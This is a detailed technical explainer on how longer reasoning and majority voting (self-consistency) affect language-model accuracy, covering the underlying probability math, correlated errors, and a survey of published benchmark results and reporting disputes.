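Training has also taught models to reason for longer before they answer, which usually helps. On Humanity's First Exam, longer reasoning helped mainly with text and symbols. On some trivial questions, however, it makes the answer worse.

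Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built such questions deliberately in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. A prompt begins with a statement such as "You have an apple and an orange", continues with one to five irrelevant items, and ends by asking how many fruits there are, to which the answer is always two. The irrelevant items are either statements with numbers and probabilities or pieces of code.

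They varied the length of reasoning in two ways. First, they asked the model for more or less reasoning. Second, they left the length unspecified, collected five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest.

On questions with irrelevant numbers, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little or not at all, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. With irrelevant code, its accuracy fell to about 80%. When the prompt contained five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy dropped from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, and it improved on the code questions when the researchers requested more reasoning. In their written reasoning, models considered the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant details.

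The comparison of short and long answers does not by itself prove that length causes the errors, because a confused model may write more. The results for Claude Opus 4 are stronger evidence, since its accuracy also fell with longer reasoning when the researchers set the amount themselves.

Whether longer reasoning lowers accuracy depends on the prompt. Gema and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high as reasoning got longer on standard arithmetic tests, including GSM8K. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the comparison on other tasks, again ranking five answers by length. Longer answers were less accurate on two benchmarks and more accurate on two others when the prompt had no distracting material. When distracting material was included, longer answers were less accurate for every model and benchmark tested.

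Irrelevant text can lower accuracy however long a model reasons. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added a red herring to questions from a graduate economics exam and found that accuracy fell by 12.6 percentage points on average. The loss was greatest on the questions the models rated as easy. This is partly unavoidable, because a model has no accuracy to lose on a question it never solves. Among questions that a model solved at least half the time without the red herring, the loss was 21.4 points. Deleting irrelevant material from a prompt may help a user more than choosing a higher reasoning setting.

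Longer answers can also be less consistent without being less accurate. Hägele and colleagues grouped each model's answers to the same science question into the shorter half and the longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but random variation caused a much larger share of the errors in the longer half.

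## How majority voting works and which errors it can correct

Majority voting runs the same model on a question several times, since its answers can vary, and picks the most common one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method at Google in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* and called it self-consistency. They expected correct reasoning to agree on the final answer more often than faulty reasoning, because a problem can have several routes to its one correct answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers.

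In one of their examples, Henry takes a 60-mile bike trip and stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The question is how far apart the stops are. When PaLM, a Google model of the time, always took the most likely token, it left out the last 15 miles and answered 40. Two sampled runs answered 25. One subtracted both distances from 60, and the other worked out that the second stop was at mile 45.

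### From several runs to one answer

The procedure has five steps.

1. **Sample.** Send the same prompt to the model k times, and have it reason before it answers. The runs must be able to differ, so the temperature has to be above 0. Wang and colleagues used 0.5 or 0.7, and 40 runs.
2. **Extract.** Take the final answer from each run with a small program and discard the reasoning. For arithmetic, Wang and colleagues took the first number after the words "The answer is".
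3. **Normalize.** Convert the answers to a common form, so that "4", "four" and "4 mugs" count as the same answer.
4. **Count.** Return the answer with the highest count.
5. **Break ties.** If several answers share the highest count, pick one of them at random. The original formula leaves this case open.

Extraction and normalization are easy to get wrong. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) found that one model seemed to give 20 different answers on a test with only four options. The number fell to four once Althoubi excluded replies that matched no option. Normalization can also repair some format errors. If three runs list the neon-sign colours with commas and two use semicolons, a program can treat all five lists as the same answer and print it with semicolons.

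Majority voting counts each final answer whether or not the reasoning behind it was sound. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, PaLM correctly answered that Albany, Georgia, is not the largest Albany in the United States, although the population figures in its reasoning were slightly off.

Giving more weight to runs where the model seems more confident has not improved on plain majority voting. Wang and colleagues weighted each answer by the probability the model had assigned to it, adjusted for length, and PaLM scored 74.1% on GSM8K, compared with 74.4% for plain voting. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods with eight open models on five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations beat plain voting after a correction for the number of comparisons, and the weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time.

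### Longer answers

Majority voting requires answers that a program can compare. Two summaries or two computer programs may be equivalent without sharing a sentence or line, so they would be counted as different answers and each would get only one vote. Wang and colleagues suggested that voting could extend to free text if there were a good measure of whether two answers agree.

Later methods measure how well the answers agree with one another. *Universal Self-Consistency* puts all the answers into one prompt and has the model pick the one most consistent with the rest. Another method scores how much the answers overlap in wording. In *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, Oh and Lee (2026) add six special tokens to the end of each finished answer. They train these tokens so that the model's internal numbers for them are similar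 when two answers reach the same conclusion. The method then returns the answer most similar to the others.

Oh and Lee generated ten answers per question and checked how often each method picked an answer from the largest group that agreed. Their method did so 93% to 97% of the time, depending on the model. Universal Self-Consistency did so 79% to 90% of the time, only slightly better than picking an answer at random (75% to 86%). The special tokens added less than 1% to the running time, but they require access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models do not have.

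On short answers, plain counting was about as accurate as the new method, so for most easy questions it is enough to ask the model to finish with a number, a word or an option letter.

### The binomial formula

Suppose a question has only two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and each run is right with probability p. With an odd number of independent runs, the vote is correct if more than half of them are. The probability of this is

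P(vote correct) = Σ C(k, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k − j), summed from j = (k + 1)/2 to k

With five runs, the vote is correct if three, four or five runs are:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

At p = 0.9, the three terms are 7.3%, 32.8% and 59.0%, which add up to 99.1%. The table gives results for other success rates and numbers of runs.

| Success rate p | 3 runs | 5 runs | 11 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
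| 0.9 | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.97% |
| 0.8 | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.8% |
| 0.6 | 64.8% | 68.3% | 75.3% |
| 0.4 | 35.2% | 31.7% | 24.7% |

Voting makes the model's more likely answer win more often. If each vote is correct with probability p = 0.9, five votes cut the error rate from 10% to 0.9%, but at p = 0.4 they raise it from 60% to 68.3%. When p is close to 0.5, voting barely changes the error rate.

When ties are broken at random, majority voting with an even number of runs is no more accurate than with one run fewer. Liu (2026) proves in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* that four votes are exactly as accurate as three, and six exactly as accurate as five. Choosing at random in a two-two tie has the same effect as discarding one of the four runs at random and taking the majority of the other three.

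### Winning with less than half the runs

Most questions have more than two possible answers, and the correct one only needs more votes than any other answer. Suppose the correct answer appears in 40% of runs. If the other 60% all give the same wrong answer, a vote over five runs is correct 31.7% of the time. If the 60% is split evenly among four wrong answers, each appears in only 15% of runs, and the vote is correct 54.9% of the time. With enough runs, the vote is almost always wrong in the first case and almost always right in the second.

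Liu proves that, with three or more options, the success rate alone cannot determine the outcome of voting. The outcome also depends on how the wrong answers are distributed.

In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed 256 runs of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, on each of 500 competition mathematics problems. The model's success rate was above one half on only 20% of the problems, but voting got 45% of them right. More than half of the problems that voting got right were ones that a single run usually failed.

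Wrong answers to easy questions are often less spread out. A mathematics problem can have thousands of plausible wrong answers, while a model that miscounts four mugs will probably say three or five. The question about the plough chains has only two answers, taut and slack, so the correct one must appear in more than half the runs to win the vote.

### Three tests with the same score

A pass@1 of 97% is compatible with very different results from voting. Consider three sets of 1,000 questions:

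- **Uniform:** every question has a success rate of 0.97.
- **All-or-nothing:** the model always answers 970 questions correctly and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the other 30.
- **Mixed:** the model always answers 950 correctly, has a success rate of 0.8 on 25, and always fails the remaining 25.

| | Uniform | All-or-nothing | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 97% | 97% | 97% |
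| pass^4 | 88.5% | 97% | 96.0% |
| Five votes | 99.97% | 97% | 97.36% |
| Unlimited votes | 100% | 97% | 97.5% |

Voting reduces the expected number of wrong answers from 30 to about 0.3 in the uniform set but has no effect in the all-or-nothing set. In the mixed set, the 25 uncertain questions account for five of the 30 errors on a single run. Five votes reduce those five errors to about 1.4 and leave the other 25 uncorrected.

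Pass^4 helps tell these sets apart. If it equals pass@1, every question has a success rate of either 0 or 1, and voting cannot help. The further it falls below pass@1, the more the answers vary between runs.

But varied answers do not guarantee that voting will help. In another set, the model always answers 950 questions correctly and has a 0.4 chance of answering each of the other 50 correctly, with only one possible wrong answer to each. Pass@1 is again 97%, and pass^4 is 95.1%, lower than in the mixed set, but voting over five runs reduces accuracy to 96.6%. Before relying on voting, a tester should check whether the correct answer is usually the most common one on questions where the runs disagree.

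Majority voting could help Astra on Humanity's First Exam if its clustered errors are random, but it would remove none of them if they are systematic. If Astra answered each affected prompt correctly 75% of the time and otherwise always gave the same wrong answer, taking the majority of five answers would remove nearly 60% of the errors.

### The voting ceiling

As the number of runs grows, the share of runs giving each answer approaches the model's probability of giving that answer, so the vote settles on the model's most common answer. Accuracy on a whole test therefore approaches the share of questions whose most common answer is correct. This limit, which extra runs cannot raise, is the *voting ceiling*. Bay and Yearick call it the modal ceiling.

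In one analysis of Llama-3.2-1B, majority voting levelled off at 45% accuracy by about 64 runs. The correct answer appeared at least once in 256 runs on 88% of the problems, so on 43% of the problems the model produced the correct answer but the vote did not choose it.

When a model's most common answer to a question is wrong but it sometimes gives the correct one, adding runs raises pass@k toward 100%, because eventually at least one run is correct. It also lowers the chance that the majority vote is correct toward zero. A rising pass@k is therefore not evidence that voting will help.

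Majority voting may also need an impractical number of runs to approach its maximum accuracy. If a question has two possible answers and each run is correct with probability p = 0.51, the majority answer is always correct with unlimited votes, but only 51.9% of the time with five. Reaching about 97.5% would take nearly 10,000 runs.

Majority voting hits a ceiling because, on some questions, a wrong answer is the most probable one in every run. Correlation between runs is not the cause, since Bay and Yearick found almost none once the question was fixed. They compared the model's success rates on each problem across five separate sessions and measured a correlation of 0.0007. A wrong answer in one run does not make the next run more likely to fail than the success rate already implies.

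Across a whole test, by contrast, runs on the same question do tend to succeed or fail together, because some questions are harder than others. If θ is the success rate on a question and s is the average over the test, the correlation is

ρ = variance of θ / (s(1 − s))

The correlation is 0 in the uniform set, 1 in the all-or-nothing set and 0.86 in the mixed set. Putting the average success rate of 97% into the binomial formula assumes a correlation of zero, so the formula predicts a majority-vote accuracy of 99.97% for all three sets, which is correct only for the uniform set.

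Bay and Yearick also use ρ to calculate how much repeated runs help in estimating a model's average accuracy. Running each question n times is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent runs, a number that can never exceed 1/ρ, which they call the correlation ceiling. At ρ = 0.5, even 10,000 runs per question are equivalent to only about two independent ones. This ceiling applies to measuring a benchmark score and doesn't determine how many votes a single question needs.

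Reasoning before answering affects voting in two opposite ways. Althoubi ran the same two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. On one mathematics test, the smaller model's rate rose from 38% to 51%. The result also held when Althoubi compared only questions that both modes had failed at least twice, so differences in which questions the modes failed cannot fully explain it.

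But the models also made fewer errors when they reasoned. The share of questions on which fewer than half of eight runs were correct fell from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled out on the mathematics test, where voting removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. A reasoning model therefore makes fewer errors, but is more likely to repeat the ones it makes. These models had 8 and 32 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in the leading commercial models.

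### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

Adding votes can improve accuracy at first and then reduce it. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* when they tested GPT-3.5 on high-school physics questions and on a fact-checking test. For one claim in the fact-checking test, the model gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time, so extra votes made the majority verdict more likely to be wrong.

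Liu constructs an example with two possible answers per question. The model has a success rate of 0.9 on 70% of the questions and 0.4 on the other 30%.

| Votes | Accuracy where p = 0.9 | Accuracy where p = 0.4 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 40.0% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 78.6% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% | 78.9% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 29.0% | 78.5% |
| 11 | 99.97% | 24.7% | 77.4% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 70.0% |

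Most of the gain in accuracy at p = 0.9 comes from the first few votes, while accuracy at p = 0.4 keeps falling as more votes are added. Two extra votes can change the result only if the vote was decided by a margin of one. Such close votes soon become rare at p = 0.9 but stay common for much longer at p = 0.4. After five votes, accuracy can barely rise any further at p = 0.9, but it can still fall by 31.7 percentage points at p = 0.4.

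For tests with two such groups, Chen and colleagues derive the best number of votes:

k* = 2 × ln[ (a / (1 − a)) × (2p₁ − 1) / (1 − 2p₂) ] / ln[ p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁)) ]

Here a is the share of questions in the first group, and p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. For Liu's example the formula gives 4.6, which is close to the actual best odd number, five.

Accuracy can also fall before it rises. Suppose the model always answers seven-twelfths of the questions correctly, and the rest are split equally between success rates of 0.2 and 0.6. Accuracy starts at 75%, falls to 73.8% with five votes and eventually rises to 79.2%. It falls first because voting initially lowers accuracy on the 0.2 questions faster than it raises accuracy on the 0.6 questions.

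A trial with only a few runs per question cannot reliably predict the effect of many more votes. Liu proves that five runs per question, on enough questions, determine the accuracy of majority voting with up to five votes, but not with seven or more. Two tests can have the same accuracy for any number of votes up to five and still differ when more votes are added.

Harder tests contain more questions on which the model's most common answer is wrong. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) found that voting helped on easy questions but was neutral or harmful on hard ones. Even in the fifth of cases where runs agreed most, the majority answer was correct only 42% to 83% of the time, depending on the model and test. The tests included graduate-level science and competition mathematics. Agreement should be a more reliable sign of a correct answer on easy questions,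 because the most common answer is more often correct.

### Mixing different models

Repeated runs of one model share its systematic errors, but another model may not make them. Suppose one model answers "five" to the mug question in 60% of runs and "four", the correct answer, in 40%. A second model answers "four" in 80% of runs and "five" in 20%. If each supplies half the votes, "four" gets 60% of them on average and wins with enough runs. The first model could not achieve this alone, but the second could, with fewer votes than the two need together.

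But different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Choosing at random among the wrong options would have given 33% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

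Faulty answer keys may explain part of this pattern. If the key is wrong, every model that answers correctly is marked as making the same mistake, and these cases make up a larger share of recorded errors for more accurate models. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, so models could choose the same one without having learned from the same data. But a tempting wrong option still outvotes the correct one, whatever makes it tempting.

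A panel of models can therefore provide far fewer independent votes than it has models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models that judged the same items were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while the expected number would have been less than one if their errors were independent. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows mathematically that when models' errors are correlated in this way, some error remains no matter how many models vote.

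Weaker models can also outvote a stronger one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 84.3% accuracy for a vote among 15 models, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Donghwan Kim (2026) tested every group of three from 30 models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. The majority vote beat the best of the three models in only 10% of groups. That comparison favours the single model, because Kim picked the best one after seeing the results. When Kim picked the best model using half the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the vote won in 19% of groups.

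Both studies compare a group vote with one answer from the best model. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) makes a fairer comparison by also taking a vote among repeated answers from a single model. It estimates the results of unlimited voting for single models and for mixtures in which some models get more votes than others. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-20B reached 90.0% alone and Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 reached 73.0%, but a mixture of the two reached 93.3%. A weaker model can therefore help if it fails on different questions.

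The gain is weak evidence, though, because it amounts to one of AIME's 30 problems. Komiyama and colleagues had also chosen the weights using the same problems. When they set the weights on the 2024 competition and tested them on the 2025 one, the mixture matched or beat its best member in 64% of 165 three-model groups. That figure includes ties, so the share of groups that improved may be lower.

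Mixing models is most promising when they are about equally accurate and fail on different questions. It would not have helped with Elorian's six visual questions, because all nine runs of three models gave the same wrong answer to each one.

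## How much accuracy voting has added in tests

Majority voting is known largely for a 2022 result by Wang and colleagues, who tested the 540-billion-parameter version of PaLM on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) reports that the model solved 56.5% of the problems with a single run and 74.4% with a vote over 40 runs. Voting removed about two-fifths of the errors but used roughly 40 times as many tokens. Results in later tests range from gains of this size to small losses.

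### Tests on newer models

In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) uses tests of two Google models to argue that voting has become wasteful as models have improved. With 20 runs instead of one, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 percentage points on HotpotQA, the reading test, which amounts to one question out of 250. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 98% to 99.2% with three runs and 99.6% with 15. Token use grew almost in proportion to the number of runs.

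The 1.6-point gain cut Pro's error rate from 2% to 0.4%. Removing four in five errors would be a major improvement for a user who needs reliable answers. But the result is fragile, because on all 500 problems it would mean a drop from ten errors to two, and Loo gives no margin of error. Loo also had a second model read the answers and choose the most consistent one instead of counting them, and that model may have corrected some mistakes itself.

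Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at about ten runs and fell slightly beyond 15. Loo attributes the drop to extra runs adding occasional wrong answers to problems the model already solves. A true majority vote would hardly ever fail this way. If 95% of runs are correct, the chance that ten or more out of 20 are wrong is less than one in ten million. The drop more likely came from the model that chose the answers, from problems where a wrong answer was the most common one, or from chance.

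Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, tested four models from different companies on 100 GSM8K problems. Five votes raised GPT-5.2 from 78% to 90%, Gemini 3 Flash from 81% to 86% and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 98% to 99%, but Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 78% to 74.3%. With 20 votes, GPT-5.2 dropped to 86%, Gemini to 83% and DeepSeek to 98%, while Claude stayed at 74.3%.

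With only 100 problems, most of these changes could be noise. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's single-run score is 69% to 86%. Only its gain with five votes is statistically significant (p = 0.031), and Mehta made eight such comparisons. Even if voting had no effect, the chance of at least one significant result among the eight would be about one in three.

The low starting scores are also suspicious. *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a far smaller model, solved 82.8% of a GSM8K sample with a single run. Mehta cut every response off at 1,024 tokens. When a response didn't clearly mark its final answer, the program could take a number after an equals sign as the answer, even though it might be an intermediate result. Some of the recorded errors were probably cut-off or misread answers,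 which voting can repair without correcting any reasoning.

In one of Mehta's examples, voting led to a wrong answer on an easy question. Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes, so the answer is $10. A single run got this right, but three of the five runs in a vote gave 12, the hourly rate.

Yang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Batch-of-Thought*, tested majority voting over three GPT-4o answers on two multiple-choice tests. On Winogrande, which asks which of two options a word in a sentence refers to, accuracy fell from 87.2% to 87.0%, or about three questions out of 1,267. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, it fell from 43.9% to 41.4%, or about 11 questions out of 448. Voting tripled the cost. The single runs used temperature 0 and the votes 0.7, so voting had to make up for any accuracy lost through more random sampling before it could show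 a gain. When added to a system in which a second agent criticises each answer, voting raised accuracy by 1.0 and 0.8 points, at four to five times the cost of that system alone.

No published test appears to measure voting on the flagship models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The closest is *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a September study of legal documents that included Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Terra and Jev. The researchers collected twelve responses per item and calculated the result of every eligible vote of three, so the comparison didn't depend on one chance selection of responses. On 30 items, voting changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 points, at exactly three times the cost. Varying the requests helped a little more on those items (+0.19 to +1.11 points), but on another 93 items the changes ranged from −1.02 to +0.36 points.

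Majority voting raised Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy on the 30 items from 82.5% to 82.9%. If the model had an 82.5% chance of answering each item correctly, a majority vote over three answers would have raised its accuracy to about 92%. Either its answers hardly varied from run to run, or losses on some items offset most of the gains on others.

### When voting hurts most questions

A small change in average accuracy can hide large changes on individual questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, ran two small open models 64 times on each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Voting over the 64 runs raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B. But it made a correct answer less likely on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

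Bahuguna formed the hypothesis on 47 questions, then recorded a prediction that voting would lower accuracy on at least a third of the other 151. The shares were 60.3% and 65.6%, so the finding does not depend on choosing a favourable measure after seeing the results.

The average still rose because gains on individual questions can be larger than losses. With many votes, a question loses accuracy only if the correct answer appears in fewer than half the runs, so the loss is always less than 50 points. If the correct answer is the most common one but appears in only 30% of the runs, voting can add up to 70 points. The largest loss was 47 points and the largest gain was 70.

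Both models did poorly on this test, and Llama's single-run score was barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Voting cannot hurt most questions in this way on a test where the most common answer is usually correct.

Bahuguna tested whether users could avoid the harm by trusting a vote only when most runs agree. The test sorted the questions by the share of runs that gave the most common answer.

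| Share of runs that agree | Qwen: most common answer correct | Llama: most common answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50% to 75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75% to 100% | 52.5% | 28.6% |

High agreement modestly predicted correctness for Qwen but did not for Llama. Llama's top group has only 35 questions, so its slightly lower figure may be chance. Bahuguna also tried a rule that accepted the answer if at least six of eight runs agreed and otherwise took a majority vote over 64 runs. The rule's accuracy stayed within 0.15 points of always using 64 votes.

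The reason is only partly clear. Plausible wrong options encourage systematic errors, which can produce high agreement, but these errors do not explain why Llama's agreement carried no information. The first version of the paper attributed this to a general mismatch between confidence and correctness. Bahuguna later withdrew that explanation and now calls the result unexplained.

The probability the model gives its chosen option is no better a guide to which run to trust. Even when one of Qwen's runs disagreed with the majority, it typically favored its own option over the next most likely one by odds of hundreds of millions to one. Bahuguna infers that the model settles on an answer during its reasoning, so the probabilities measured when it writes the letter no longer show any uncertainty.

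Stronger models can also repeat the same wrong answer. Bahuguna cites a test by Zhang and colleagues in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. In 60% of the errors, at least 80% of the answers to harmless rewordings of the question were the same. Treating agreement as a sign of correctness would therefore miss most of the errors.

### Where voting still gains a lot

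Voting continues to work well in mathematics. Parascandolo and colleagues compared four votes with a single run for three open reasoning models, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, QwQ-32B and a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Average accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition and GPQA Diamond rose from 64.5% to 71.8%. The single-run figures came from an earlier paper, so differences in set-up may account for part of the gain.

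Taking ten votes raised the accuracy of four small models from 51.9% to 56.7% across three sets of mathematics problems. The largest gain was Mistral-7B's on GSM8K, from 44.8% to 62.2%, which is close to PaLM's gain even though Mistral-7B is much smaller.

AI companies have reported similar gains with 64 votes. On AIME 2024, OpenAI's o1 rose from 74% to 83%, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, rose from 71.0% to 86.7%. xAI's Grok 3 rose from 77.3% to 93.3% on AIME 2025, according to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025).

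Voting can also help with long research tasks. In *PANINI-DR* (2026), an agent called SLEUTH averaged 55.5% accuracy per run on 150 research questions, while a vote over eight runs reached 64.7%. Choosing a correct run whenever one existed would have given 70.0%, so voting achieved nearly two-thirds of the possible gain. But a different agent design reached 73.3% with slightly less computation.

The size of the gain in SLEUTH also depends on the baseline. Voting scored 9.2 points higher than an average sampled run, but 7.4 points higher than a run that always took the most likely token, which scored 57.3%. Without voting, a user would have chosen the most-likely-token run.

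### What separates large gains from small ones

The table lists the mathematics results first. In every row, a vote over k runs used roughly k times as many tokens as one run. "Errors removed" is the gain divided by the single-run error rate. The AIME and GPQA Diamond rows for three open models are averages calculated from the separate scores that Parascandolo and colleagues list.

| Model | Test | Votes | One run | Vote | Change in points | Errors removed |
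|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-540B | GSM8K | 40 | 56.5% | 74.4% | +17.9 | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 10 | 44.8% | 62.2% | +17.4 | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 10 | 82.8% | 89.6% | +6.8 | 40% |
| OLMo-2-7B | GSM8K | 10 | 84.2% | 85.0% | +0.8 | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | GSM8K, 100 problems | 5 | 78% | 90% | +12 | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | GSM8K, 100 problems | 5 | 81% | 86% | +5 | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | GSM8K, 100 problems | 5 | 98% | 99% | +1 | 50% |
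| Claude Opus 4.5 | GSM8K, 100 problems | 5 | 78% | 74.3% | −3.7 | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MATH-500 | 15 | 98% | 99.6% | +1.6 | 80% |
| Three open reasoning models | AIME | 4 | 65.6% | 74.8% | +9.2 | 27% |
| o1 | AIME 2024 | 64 | 74% | 83% | +9 | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | AIME 2024 | 64 | 71.0% | 86.7% | +15.7 | 54% |
| Grok 3 | AIME 2025 | 64 | 77.3% | 93.3% | +16.0 | 70% |
| SLEUTH | Research questions | 8 | 55.5% | 64.7% | +9.2 | 21% |
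| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | HotpotQA | 20 | Not stated | Not stated | +0.4 | Unknown |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Legal documents, 30 items | 3 | 82.5% | 82.9% | +0.4 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | Winogrande | 3 | 87.2% | 87.0% | −0.2 | None |
| GPT-4o | GPQA | 3 | 43.9% | 41.4% | −2.5 | None |
| Three open reasoning models | GPQA Diamond | 4 | 61.1% | 63.2% | +2.1 | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA Diamond | 64 | 34.2% | 36.9% | +2.7 | 4% |
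| Llama-3-8B | GPQA Diamond | 64 | 27.3% | 31.3% | +4.0 | 6% |

How much voting helps depends more on the kind of question than on the age or strength of the model. Voting removed at least a quarter of the errors in 11 of the 13 mathematics rows, but never more than 6% on Winogrande or either version of GPQA. The fairest comparison is between the two rows for the three open reasoning models, because both rows used the same number of votes and had similar starting scores. Voting added 9.2 points on AIME and 2.1 on GPQA Diamond.

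One likely reason is that an AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so wrong answers tend to scatter, while a GPQA question has only three wrong options. The errors may also differ in kind, since a slip in a long calculation is often random, while an error in what the model learned about chemistry will recur across runs. These results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Simhadri (2026) found a similar split with Gemini 2.5 Flash at fixed token budgets. Voting was the most accurate method on GSM8K, but on HotpotQA and the fact-checking test FEVER, it did worse than having the model criticise a failed attempt and try again. The retrying method had an advantage because it used the answer key to decide when to stop.

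A model's starting accuracy is a poor predictor of how much voting will add. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B began within two points of each other on GSM8K, but voting raised Llama's accuracy by 6.8 points and OLMo's by 0.8. A model that starts with low accuracy can also gain little. Mistral-7B solved 20.2% of MathQA problems with one run and 20.8% with ten votes. Starting accuracy does limit the possible gain, however. Astra scored 97.8% on Humanity's First Exam, so voting could add at most 2.2 points.

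Many easy questions, such as counting coffee mugs, are more like the multiple-choice tests than like AIME, so the large gains in competition mathematics are weak evidence that voting would fix errors on such questions.

Once a vote has about eight runs, further runs tend to add little. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested three open reasoning models on 150 competition problems. Going from eight runs to 16 changed the models' scores from 71.3% to 69.6%, from 78.0% to 81.3%, and from 84.0% to 84.2%. When the vote over 16 runs was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the runs 43% of the time, so in most of these cases no way of choosing among them could have helped.

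Ma and Zhang had each model write eight programs to compute the answer, and replaced the majority vote when at least six programs gave the same answer and it differed from the vote. This raised accuracy by 2.6 points and never replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Applying the same rule to eight more runs of ordinary reasoning instead raised accuracy by only 0.15 points.

Extra runs matter mainly when the vote is close. In *Route-Verify-Vote* (2026), all 16 runs agreed on 457 of 1,000 questions. Adding 16 more runs for the 201 closest questions changed the winning answer on 33 of them, not always for the better. But many wrong answers win by a wide margin. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3.5-9B planned sequences of tool calls. On 24 of the 25 tasks where a wrong plan won the vote, the same plan won again in a separate set of runs.

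### Averaging and voting in published scores

A published score "over 64 runs" may be the average accuracy of the runs or the accuracy of a vote among them. Averaging gives a more precise estimate of how accurate a single run is, whereas voting tests a different system that uses 64 times the computation.

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 30 questions correctly, and each question has only one plausible wrong answer. A single run scores 60% on average, with a standard deviation of about nine points. Averaging the scores of 64 runs reduces the standard deviation to about one point but leaves the expected score at 60%. Taking a majority vote on each question across 64 runs raises the expected score to about 95%.

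*When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) defines *Maj@k* as the expected accuracy of a vote over k runs, averaged over all the ways to draw k runs from a larger pool. This gives a precise score for the voting system, but that score is not comparable with another model's pass@1.

OpenAI brought voted scores to wide attention in September 2024, when it announced o1. Its chart showed single-run accuracy as solid bars and the gain from a "consensus" of 64 runs as lighter shading on top. DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1 also listed the two separately, with pass@1, averaged over several runs, in one column and the voted score, *cons@64*, in another.

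The distinction became controversial a month later, when xAI launched Grok 3. On AIME 2025, xAI reported 93.3% for Grok 3 and 90.8% for Grok 3 mini, both with 64 votes, against 86.6% for OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting. According to Data Phoenix, an OpenAI employee objected on X that the comparison was uneven because o3-mini's score did not come from a vote. On single attempts, Grok 3 scored 77.3% and Grok 3 mini 82%, both below o3-mini's score.

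Igor Babushkin of xAI replied that OpenAI had also published misleading charts, although those mainly compared OpenAI's own models with one another. The dispute did not undermine all of xAI's claims. *Grok 3 Scales Up* notes that Grok 3 mini in its usual mode beat o3-mini at high effort on AIME 2024, GPQA and the programming test LiveCodeBench.

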